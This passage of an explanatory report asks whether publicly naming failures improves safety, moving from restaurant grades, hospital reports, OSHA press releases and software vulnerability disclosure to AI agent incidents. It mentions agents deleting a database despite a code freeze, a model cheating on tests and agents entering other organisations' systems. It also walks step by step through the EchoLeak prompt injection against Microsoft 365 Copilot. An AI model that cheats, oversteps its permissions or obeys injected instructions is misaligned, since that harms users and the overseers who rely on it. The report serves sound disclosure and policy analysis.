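Ho and colleagues began to question the study while designing a trial of restaurant grades for Seattle. They wanted to use the same measure of illness, hospital admissions, but found that it varied too much from year to year for their trial to reliably detect even a 20% fall. To find out why Los Angeles had looked so different, they extended the admissions data from 5 years to 26 and gathered the reports of food-borne illness that doctors and laboratories must send to the authorities.

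The longer record includes one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in Californian history, which hit Southern California and peaked around 1994. It spread mostly through contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, so illness was already falling across the region when Los Angeles introduced its grades. Northern California had escaped the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state made the end of the outbreak look like a benefit of the grades.

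Neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants, shows this most clearly.

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles starts grading) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998 the rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County.

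Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, which applies a statistical model to places where nothing changed. They treated the other Southern Californian counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998. None of these counties had changed its policy, although San Diego and Riverside had been grading restaurants for decades. A sound model should have estimated an effect close to zero, but this one estimated that the imaginary grades had cut admissions by 24% to 27%, the same range as for the real grades in Los Angeles.

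The model also had a technical fault. Jin and Leslie wanted to remove two kinds of change that had nothing to do with grades: statewide changes in food-related illness, and changes in how often people in Los Angeles went to hospital for digestive problems of any kind. The calculation should be:

effect of grades = (change in food-related admissions in Los Angeles − the same change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − the same change elsewhere)

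This needs four trends, but the original model allowed only three. It lacked an interaction term to let food-related and other digestive admissions move differently outside Los Angeles, so it gave both the same average trend there, even though one was falling and the other was rising. The next table shows how this affects the results when the rest of Southern California is the comparison. The figures are changes in the logarithm of admissions, where −0.20 means a fall of about 18%.

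| Admissions | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California, actual | Rest of Southern California, in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-related | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Other digestive | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.05 |

With the actual trends, Ho and colleagues get an effect of 0.02, which is practically nothing. The faulty model gives −0.28, a fall of about 24%. (Rounding explains why the table gives slightly different answers.)

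The outbreak is a more serious problem for the finding than the missing term. When Ho and colleagues added the term but kept the rest of California as the comparison and the original list of illnesses, compulsory grades still appeared to cut admissions by about 18%. The effect disappeared when they also either switched the comparison to Southern California or added campylobacter, a very common food-borne infection that the original list left out.

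### The reply and the answer to it

Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, a reply to a paper with the same main title. They found that food-related hospital admissions fell much more in Los Angeles than in central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, but suggested that the grades might have benefited the neighbouring counties too.

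In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) explain why this is unlikely. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. Any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. Instead, the model's estimated effect is the same size across the whole region within the first quarter of 1998. Jin and Leslie's own 2003 figures make that timing even harder to believe, because the average restaurant spent about 85% of that quarter still waiting for the inspection that would give it a card.

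The spillover theory is meant to defend the original study, but it also undermines it, because the study compared Los Angeles with its neighbours and assumed that grades didn't affect the neighbours. When Handan-Nader and Ho added just two earlier years of data, 1993 and 1994, they found that trends in Los Angeles and the north already differed before grading began.

The two sides also disagreed about campylobacter. Jin and Leslie cited research saying that it rarely causes outbreaks in restaurants, while Handan-Nader and Ho cited an estimate linking nearly half of confirmed cases to restaurant meals. But they now agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Jin and Leslie accept that results with the interaction term are more trustworthy, and that media attention, political pressure and food-safety education could have affected the outcome in Los Angeles.

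The outbreak alone explains the size, timing and geography of the fall, so it is by far the better explanation. Some spillover is still possible, perhaps through restaurant chains that raised their standards everywhere. Nobody in this dispute re-examined the findings on revenue and inspection scores. Grades may well have changed where people in Los Angeles ate, but there is no good evidence that they reduced illness.

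### A randomised trial in Seattle

*Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) describes a randomized trial of restaurant window ratings in King County, which includes Seattle. The ratings ranged from "Excellent" to "Needs to improve", and most depended on serious violations over a restaurant's last four inspections. Every restaurant had to be in the system by the end of 2017, so the researchers couldn't leave any area out. They divided the county into four regions with similar histories of food-borne illness and randomly chose the order in which the regions would start. They then compared regions that already had ratings with those still waiting for them.

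The trial had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in illness. It found no appreciable effect on illness or hospital admissions.

A separate team of inspectors, trained by the federal Food and Drug Administration, also watched restaurants for 18 months without grading them. This let the researchers distinguish changes in the kitchens from changes in the official scores. The team saw no appreciable change in how restaurants handled food, while the county's own inspectors may have become less likely to record serious violations for the same practices. The public seemed to complain more about food poisoning, though Handan-Nader and colleagues doubt that this will last.

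This is the best study of restaurant grades, but because regions started at different times, it can measure effects only until the last region joined. It would therefore miss a benefit that took years to build up. It could also have missed a small improvement.

One reason grades might do little for health may be that illnesses are hard to trace to a restaurant. Between 2011 and 2016 the county health department received 3,280 complaints from diners. Laboratory tests traced only 21 of them to a particular restaurant, and investigators called another 69 probable. Because customers can rarely prove that a restaurant made them ill, owners have more reason to worry about inspections than about making customers ill. Agent failures are often easier to trace, because an action such as deleting a database usually leaves a log.

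### New York and later restaurant studies

New York City introduced letter grades for restaurants in July 2010. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, compared salmonella cases in the city with those in the rest of the state. In the five years after grading began, the city's rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state, compared with the trend before. The average rate fell from 15.8 to 12.6 cases per 100,000 people in the city, and from 12.9 to 12.0 in the rest of the state.

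However, infections fell almost as fast in the counties around the city, which didn't have the grades (7.5% a year, compared with 8.8% in the city). Firestone and Hedberg suggest that commuters benefited from cleaner restaurants in Manhattan. This explanation is more plausible here than in Southern California, since about 550,000 people travel into Manhattan from outside the city. But something else could also have been reducing salmonella in the whole area.

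A comparison of the city with a weighted mix of other places is inconclusive. It estimates 0.31 fewer cases per 100,000 people each quarter, with a 95% interval from 1.41 fewer to 0.80 more. The city had about four cases per 100,000 in a typical quarter before grading, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of a fifth.

In a draft paper, *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?*, Meltzer, Rothbart and colleagues (2015) found that restaurants' final inspection scores improved by about 17% when grading began and continued to improve slowly afterwards. They found no clear effect on sales. The grades may not explain all of the improvement, because the city attached other rewards to them. Restaurants with an A were inspected once a year, those with a B twice and those with a C three times. From January 2011, restaurants with an A also paid no fines for the violations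 inspectors found. Owners might have cleaned their kitchens to avoid fines and inspections even if customers ignored the grades.

New York also lets restaurants contest a bad grade before publishing it. An owner who gets a B or C can post a "Grade Pending" card until a tribunal hears the case. Meltzer and colleagues report that after grading began, such restaurants became much more likely to win a better score at the tribunal. That could mean that inspectors make mistakes, or that owners now find it worthwhile to fight over small points.

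Two more recent studies, funded through the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had much more favourable results. Henderson (2022) describes the first, a survey of government inspection agencies, in *Displaying Restaurant Inspection Grades Linked to Fewer Foodborne Illness Outbreaks*. Agencies that posted results at the restaurant had 55% fewer outbreaks on average than those that posted them only online, and agencies that used grades had 61% fewer than those that didn't. The second study examined national outbreak records for 2016 to 2018 and found the same pattern.

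These are only associations, and the first study is particularly weak. Only 149 of 790 agencies answered the survey, and those that grade restaurants may differ from the others in many ways. Agencies that posted results also received 38% fewer complaints from the public, and the second study found that places with more complaints recorded more outbreaks. Some agencies may therefore have recorded fewer outbreaks because fewer people reported them. AI incident counts also depend on how many people report incidents.

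The format may matter more than these studies could show. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp displayed San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by another 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one. People saw the information while choosing where to eat, and the alert marked the places to avoid. But the study measured purchase intentions rather than meals eaten, and it doesn't show that anyone avoided getting sick.

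### Wisconsin's public and private hospital reports

Publicity might work only because organisations learn of their own failings from it. If so, a private letter would work just as well without humiliating anyone. A study of Wisconsin hospitals tested this directly.

In 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers that buys health care together, published *QualityCounts*, a report on 24 hospitals in the south of the state. It rated each hospital as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected for deaths and complications in several kinds of care. The Alliance put the report in the local newspaper, on a website and in libraries, and some employers sent it to their staff.

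*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared these 24 hospitals with the state's other 98 general hospitals. A random draw decided which of those 98 got their results privately and which got nothing. The 24 were in the public report because the Alliance dealt with them, so only the comparison between private reports and no reports was randomized. Hospitals in all three groups had similar sizes and scores at the start, which makes the comparison between public and private reports more credible, but the Alliance may already have been pressing its own hospitals to improve.

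After about nine months, the researchers asked hospital managers what they were doing to improve care. Hospitals in the public report described an average of 3.4 out of seven possible efforts in obstetrics, compared with 2.5 in the private group and 2.0 in the group with no report. The gap was much wider among hospitals with poor obstetric scores. Many of them blamed heavy bleeding after birth for their low scores, and the share working to reduce it was 88% in the public group, 27% in the private group and 9% in the group with no report.

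The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and managers whose hospitals have just appeared in the newspaper have a reason to overstate how much they are doing. The follow-up study, *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005), used patient records to see what had changed after two years.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with poor obstetric scores in 2001 | 8 | 15 | 12 |
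| Still poor two years later | 1 | 10 | 7 |

Hospitals that start with unusually bad results often improve by chance, but this should happen in all three groups. The difference between the groups is therefore good evidence that publicity helped, though it depends on very few hospitals. Hibbard and colleagues report a 4% probability that differences this large would arise by chance. If one more hospital in the public group had stayed poor, the same test would give about 15%.

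A second analysis included hospitals at every level and adjusted for their size. Hospitals with public or private reports did better than those with no report, but the public and private groups did not differ significantly. The researchers attributed the lack of difference to one large regional hospital, the only one in the public group whose rating fell. Without it, the public group again did better than the private group. They were right to report both results, but a hospital's failure to fit the pattern isn't a good reason to prefer the result that excludes it. The safest conclusion is that telling hospitals about their results helped, and that publishing them probably helped the worst hospitals more.

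Hospitals' shares of patients didn't change significantly in the year after the report, even for the poor performers. This isn't surprising, because more than 85% of doctors in the area belonged to groups tied to a particular hospital, so changing hospitals usually meant changing doctors. Managers hadn't expected to lose patients, but those at low-scoring hospitals did expect damage to their hospital's public image.

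They were right to worry. Before the report, 40% of people surveyed could name a hospital with a lower rating. Right after it, 63% of those who had come across the report could do so, and 46% still could two years later. Companies may therefore respond to publicity even if their sales don't change.

Hibbard and colleagues thought that a report needs wide circulation, a clear display of the best and worst performers, and the prospect of another report within a year or two. Hospitals in the public group expected a second report, and most of the low scorers thought they would do better in it. The Alliance never published one, so the expectation may have been enough.

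Evidence from other hospitals is less encouraging. The 2018 Cochrane review of public performance data, by Metcalfe and colleagues, covered 12 studies. It found low-certainty evidence that publication may make little or no difference to which providers patients use or how providers perform, though it may slightly improve some patient outcomes. The 2011 edition found only four suitable studies and no consistent evidence of a benefit. Wisconsin's report was unusually easy to read and well publicised, so it probably achieved more than a typical hospital report would.

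### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The strongest evidence for naming companies comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and fines employers that break safety rules. In 2009 it began issuing press releases about employers with large penalties, generally $40,000 or more. Local newspapers and trade publications often reported on these releases.

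The economist Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine. An employer that owes $41,000 has probably run its workplace about as badly as one that owes $39,000, and the two fines are about equally burdensome. But OSHA would normally issue a press release about only the first. If later outcomes differ within many such pairs, publicity is the likely cause. The method would fail if inspectors raised fines above the cutoff for the employers they most wanted to expose, although OSHA's rules for calculating fines limit their ability to do this.

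Johnson mainly studied how a press release about one workplace affected others nearby. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Injuries also fell, which more lenient inspections would not explain. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release.

Despite that last figure, OSHA could not replace inspections with press releases, because each release depended on an inspection that had uncovered a violation and led to a large fine. The results also apply most directly to fines near $40,000, far above a typical OSHA fine, and might not hold if the agency publicised every minor offence.

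Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved safety to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The effect was stronger where workers had more bargaining power. Workers who read about a dangerous factory nearby may ask about safety at their own, and a union can turn those questions into demands. The same press release has less effect where workers can't easily object or leave.

### What AI agents have in common with these cases

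The workplace study suggests that publicity works best when the violation is verified, peers recognise themselves in the case, and the audience has power over the company. Nobody has tested this combination on its own, and the other studies fit it only in part. King County's ratings, for instance, came from official inspections but didn't reduce illness. These conditions therefore indicate where publicity about AI agents is more likely to work, but they don't guarantee that it will.

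OSHA names an employer only after an inspector has visited the site and identified the rule it broke. Most entries in AI incident databases rely instead on press reports or company statements. Leaderboard results are better verified because the tester has a record of each run, but an agent that cheats on a test hasn't necessarily broken a rule its developer agreed to follow. This makes it easier for the company to dismiss a bad score.

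Managers at the Wisconsin hospitals whose scores were published rated the report's validity at 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those with the lowest obstetric scores were the most critical. The poor performers still improved, so a company's complaints about a score don't prove that the score has failed. But an AI company has stronger grounds for complaint if it can't see the scenarios or check the judge's labels. Official findings would be harder to dismiss, but California's law keeps the reports that could lead to them confidential.

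The effect Johnson found was largest among employers in the same line of work and the same area, which could easily imagine being named in the next press release. Leading AI developers fit this description well because they are few, build similar products and watch each other closely. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched its own test records, which looks very much like how a nearby factory would respond, though one example can't show how common this is.

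This pattern fits deployers less well, because a small company that lets a coding agent work on its database may never hear about the PocketOS incident or may think its own settings are safer. For deployers, a trade publication article describing the mistake might achieve more than a national headline about the model.

AI leaderboards have an advantage over Wisconsin's single report because developers can expect the tester to examine their next model too. New releases may make a poor score useless to customers within months, but the score can still influence how a developer trains its next model.

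**An audience with power over the company.** Many people harmed by agents have little power over the companies responsible. Hugging Face couldn't have stopped the attack by taking business away from OpenAI, and the owner of a hacked website may have no relationship with the developer. Business customers have more influence, especially if they can switch models without rebuilding their software. They are also more likely than the public to read a detailed table before buying.

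AI researchers may be the closest equivalent to the workers in Johnson's study. They have unusual bargaining power because they are hard to replace and rivals want to hire them. But factory workers want a safer factory partly to avoid getting hurt, while an agent's failures mostly hurt people outside the company, so AI staff must care about strangers or their employer's reputation to apply the same pressure. Some clearly do, but managers can ignore them, as they reportedly did at OpenAI. A public record of failures could strengthen these employees' case if they are willing to use it.

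## What publishing software vulnerabilities achieved

Software security is the closest precedent for publicizing AI agent failures. People who find software flaws usually work outside the company that made the product and have no legal power over it, but their findings often appear in a public catalogue under the product's name. Researchers have worked this way for decades, so there is evidence on whether publicity gets flaws fixed. Some agent failures have already gone through the same system.

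### One flaw from private report to public entry

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of a security start-up, privately told Microsoft about the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the Agent Incident Registry lists as a demonstration. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and it worked like this:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for the employee so that Microsoft's filter misses them.
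2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential company material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts some of the confidential text into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the text to the attacker.

Microsoft took about five months to fix the vulnerability. Aim's chief technology officer told Fortune that this was unusually long, partly because the attack was so new that it took time to reach the right teams. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found related problems in May. Aim waited until the repair was complete before publishing in June. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

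Microsoft also gave the flaw an identifier, CVE-2025-32711. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that the US government funds. An identifier lets customers, researchers and makers of security tools know that they are all discussing the same flaw. Hundreds of organisations can issue identifiers, including many software companies that issue them for their own products. An issuer can reserve an identifier while the flaw is secret and publish the entry later.

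The entry usually carries a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer answers set questions about how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do. If the damage can spread beyond the flawed component, version 3.1 of the system uses this formula:

score = 1.08 × (exploitability + impact), rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

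Microsoft's assessment gave EchoLeak 3.9 for exploitability and 4.7 for impact. The sum was multiplied by 1.08 because the damage could spread beyond Copilot, which made the score 9.3, rated critical. A scorer who thought the damage would stay within Copilot and consist only of exposed data would leave out the multiplier and put the impact at 3.6, for a score of 7.5, rated high. Neither score measures how likely an attack is.

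### Deadlines

Aim and Microsoft followed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Without a deadline, a company may take as long as it likes. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, explains that its researchers worked without deadlines for over a decade, during which many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

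Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* now gives a vendor (the maker of the product) 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so a flaw patched on day 47 becomes public on day 77. Otherwise it publishes them on day 90. A vendor can ask for up to 14 more days to finish a patch, which moves publication to day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days.

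Under these rules, the details of EchoLeak would probably have come out in April, while Microsoft was still working on the fix. The deadline might have led Microsoft to finish sooner, or attackers might have learned a working method from the published details.

Project Zero reports that vendors had fixed 95.5% of its flaws in time by 29 July 2025. The figure is 96.9% for flaws since February 2015, when the team began to offer the 14-day extension. Subtracting the later flaws from the total gives a comparison with the earlier ones:

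| | Before the extension | Since the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a 90-day deadline | 204 | 1,927 |
| Not fixed within 90 days | 35 (17%) | 298 (15%) |
| Published without a fix | 35 (17%) | 60 (3%) |

Vendors miss the 90-day mark about as often as they did at the start, and most of the improvement comes from the two-week extension. Some vendors may have used the extension only because it was available. Still, fixing a flaw within 104 days is far better than taking six months, as some vendors used to.

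These are Google's own figures, and they have no comparison group. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized the flaws it reported over reports that had no deadline. Part of the gain may therefore have come from delaying fixes for flaws that others reported.

Since July 2025 the team has been trying an approach closer to plain naming. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it publishes the names of the vendor and product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). One aim is to warn other companies that build on the product and will need to pass the fix on to their customers.

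### Whether publication speeds up repair

The best-known study of whether disclosure affects how quickly vendors patch is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). It compares patching times for flaws that became public before the vendor had a patch with those for flaws that stayed secret for longer. The records came from SecurityFocus, a security website, and from CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports to vendors and publishes them later.

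Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day while a flaw was secret, it would take about 69 days to reach a 50% chance of a patch. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, it would take about 27 days.

The effect could be smaller than this, because the flaws were not disclosed at random. Attackers may already be using a flaw that leaks early, in which case the vendor would hurry to fix it anyway. But the researchers found a similar result in a second dataset. They also found that vendors responded more slowly when someone other than CERT disclosed the flaw, perhaps because vendors take a well-known publisher more seriously or because CERT handles more important flaws.

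Falling share prices may give vendors one reason to care about published flaws. Telang and Wattal, in *Do Security Vulnerability Announcements Impact Software Vendors*, collected reports of flaws from newspapers and industry sources and found that a vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value on average when the news came out. Telang and Wattal (2005), *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, found that the fall was larger if the flaw was severe or no patch was ready. It was no larger when an outsider had found the flaw, so investors don't seem to have given companies credit for reporting their own.

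The average loss of $0.86 billion mostly reflects the size of a few very large companies, since a 0.6% loss comes to that much only if the average company is worth about $143 billion. A 0.6% fall is also well within a normal day's movement for most shares. The penalty for having no patch ready is more useful to know about, because it gives a company a reason to prepare a fix before the news breaks.

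### Attacks after disclosure

Publication also helps attackers find flaws to exploit. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) used data from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. The earlier attacks had gone on for about ten months on average but had been rare, so secrecy had protected nearly everyone except the first victims.

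Releasing a fix can also lead to attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that attacks jumped when a vendor patched a flaw the public hadn't known about, then gradually declined. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then target anyone who hasn't installed the update.

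Project Zero answers that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers. It says most attacks need a chain of several flaws, of which it usually publishes only one, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in. This argument was reasonable when the rest of the work took an expert weeks, but AI has weakened it. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that were already public and patched, and think AI may be helping attackers analyse the patches.

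Reports of many agent failures are much less useful to attackers than reports of software vulnerabilities. The details of EchoLeak could help someone attack a company, but a report that an agent deleted its user's database would give an attacker almost no help, so there is less reason to keep that kind of failure secret while the company looks for a fix.

### Who decides what counts

Microsoft wrote the official entry on its own flaw and gave the flaw a high score. But a vendor can also decide that a report doesn't describe a vulnerability and refuse to issue an identifier. The finder can then appeal within the CVE programme or publish without an identifier, though some finders have faced legal threats for publishing.

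Taking the decision away from vendors also causes problems. In 2023 an anonymous person obtained an identifier for an old bug in curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. If a user told curl to wait an extremely long time before retrying, it might retry too soon. The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds scores to CVE entries, gave this bug 9.8 out of 10. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, contested the entry. It is now labeled "disputed", and the database cut the score to 3.3. The curl project has since become an issuer itself, so Stenberg's team controls new entries about its own code.

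The number of entries also depends on how readily each issuer creates them. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a very common operating system, became an issuer in 2024. They give a CVE number to almost any fix that might affect security. According to Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks exploited flaws, CVE counts have grown partly because more organisations can now file entries.

### The surge of 2026

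That can't explain the increase in 2026. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search code. The number of flaws Microsoft published rose even more abruptly, from about 100 a month before June to 1,415 in October.

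The danger from software flaws doesn't seem to have grown as fast as the number published. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports Cisco security researchers' finding that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Attackers had used only one of Microsoft's 1,415 flaws when the company published them. VulnCheck puts the exploited share of all flaws at a steady 1.4%, which would mean the number exploited also roughly doubled. Cisco and VulnCheck use different lists, so the exact growth in exploited flaws is uncertain.

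### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic has been one of the most visible contributors to the surge. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners a powerful Claude model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. It records these findings in a public ledger.

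Most entries in the ledger don't name the project at first. Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters that works as a fingerprint of the finding, and reveals the details when the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then check that the details match the hash. This lets outsiders count findings without giving attackers a list of targets, and AI companies could use the same method for agent incidents they aren't ready to describe.

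VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reviews the ledger as it stood on 2 November. Of its 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419, leaving 5,276. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) divides these into 217 marked fixed, 4,866 more that maintainers had received, and 193 that Anthropic hadn't yet sent.

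On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck calls the results "a staggering failure". But Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patches as of the same date, or 12% of 5,087 reported flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 covers only entries with the status "fixed". The 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic. The larger number is the better measure of repair. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and KIberblick itself runs a small AI scanning service.

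The trend looks different if we go back to the dashboard's figures for May, which Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched has doubled, so it's hard to call the project a failure on this evidence. Anthropic also added 4,613 of the ledger's entries after 8 September, so many maintainers have probably had less than 90 days to respond. But the backlog has tripled because Anthropic is sending reports much faster than maintainers are fixing the flaws.

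Checking is also slow. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94.2% of those to be real, including some that somebody had already reported and some that the maintainers won't fix. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this independent check.

Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. According to an analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public posts, because its team couldn't keep up with the number of private reports from all sources.

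Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter. For reports sent from January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic reasons that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so the flaw may not stay secret for three months. That is probably true, and models can also help write patches, but somebody still has to check and release them.

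Anthropic has also struggled to keep to its old 90-day deadline. It is holding serious reports that are already past that deadline, and has given the maintainers another 30 days before it publishes. Zorz (2026) observes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. The extra time helps the maintainers and may well protect users, but it also makes the next deadline a little less believable. The threat of publication works best on a company like Microsoft, which can assign more people to the problem. A volunteer with a full-time job elsewhere may not be able to respond at all.

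### How well agent failures fit

EchoLeak fits the CVE system well. It affected a particular product, an attacker could exploit it, Microsoft could reproduce it, and a software change stopped it. The same is true of many faults in an agent's harness, such as a missing approval step or an access token with too many permissions.

The deletion at Replit doesn't fit the CVE system, which is for weaknesses that someone could exploit. No attacker exploited anything at Replit. The flaw would also be hard to describe, because the agent ignored a code freeze once, with one user's project and instructions, and might have obeyed it on the next run. A new rule in the harness could stop agents from deleting live databases, but it wouldn't make the model better at following instructions in general.

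Reproducing a fault is much harder when it only happens occasionally. If an agent misbehaves in a proportion p of runs, the number of runs a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p

A CVE entry can list the version that fixes a flaw, but an agent's developer can often show only that a failure has become rarer. At GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8%, a tester would need about 370 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it cheat at least once. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, the tester would need about 30,000. If a tester sees no cheating in 370 runs after a supposed fix, the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%.

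CVSS severity scores also don't account for how often a system fails on its own, so an agent that deletes a database once in a million runs would score the same as one that does it every week.

A tendency that has been fixed can also come back, because developers replace their models every few months and each new one may behave differently. Programmers catch returning bugs by keeping a test for each one and running it on every new version. An AI developer could likewise test each new model on scenarios from past agent incidents, but would have to measure how often it fails in each one.

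Even EchoLeak was only partly an ordinary bug. Microsoft closed the route by which the data got out, but language models can still treat text in a document as if it were an instruction. Someone who sees the CVE entry marked as fixed could easily think the whole problem is solved. So it makes sense to reserve CVE entries for faults that a particular change can fix, and to measure a model's tendencies with repeated tests.

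### Flaw disclosure for AI systems

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a disclosure system for general-purpose AI that would cover both kinds of problem. A 2023 case shows the need for it. Researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it print personal information from its training data. They told OpenAI before publishing, but they had no established way to find out which other companies' models had the same weakness and warn those companies.

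The proposal has three parts:

- **A standard report.** It would identify the system and version, describe the flaw, and estimate how severe and how common it is. The estimate of how common it is supplies what CVSS leaves out.
- **Disclosure programmes.** Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, including ones that have nothing to do with security, and protect researchers who follow the rules.
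- **A coordination centre.** It would pass each report to every company that might be affected, much as CERT does for software.

Developers have made some progress on the second part. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards on a whole set of dangerous questions. These programmes were narrow, and OpenAI's required participants to keep their findings confidential, so the findings could improve the model without putting public pressure on the company.

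OpenAI went further in March 2026 with a bounty for safety problems, including attacks that take over a user's agent. These attacks qualify only if they work at least half the time. OpenAI needs some threshold to avoid the kind of flood of reports that curl received, but this one is very high for a product with so many users. An attack that works 1% of the time wouldn't qualify, even though it would succeed about 10,000 times in a million attempts.

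The coordination centre seems to be the part that AI is furthest from having. When OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems in 2026, the company had to send the warnings itself, and its notice to the Australian government went to a general inbox. A software researcher who can't reach a vendor can ask CERT to step in. A similar body for AI could have found the right official in Canberra and asked the other developers whether their agents had also got into those systems.

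## How AI developers responded to being named or scored

Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of face-analysis software, is the best-documented case of AI companies improving a product after researchers named them. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman, and found that all three made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. They followed a process much like coordinated disclosure in software security, sending their paper to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++, on 19 December 2017, before publication. That copy left out the company names. The New York Times reported the study on 9 February 2018, and the published version named all three companies.

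### What changed after Gender Shades

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and the small face recognition firm Kairos. The table shows the gap between each service's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
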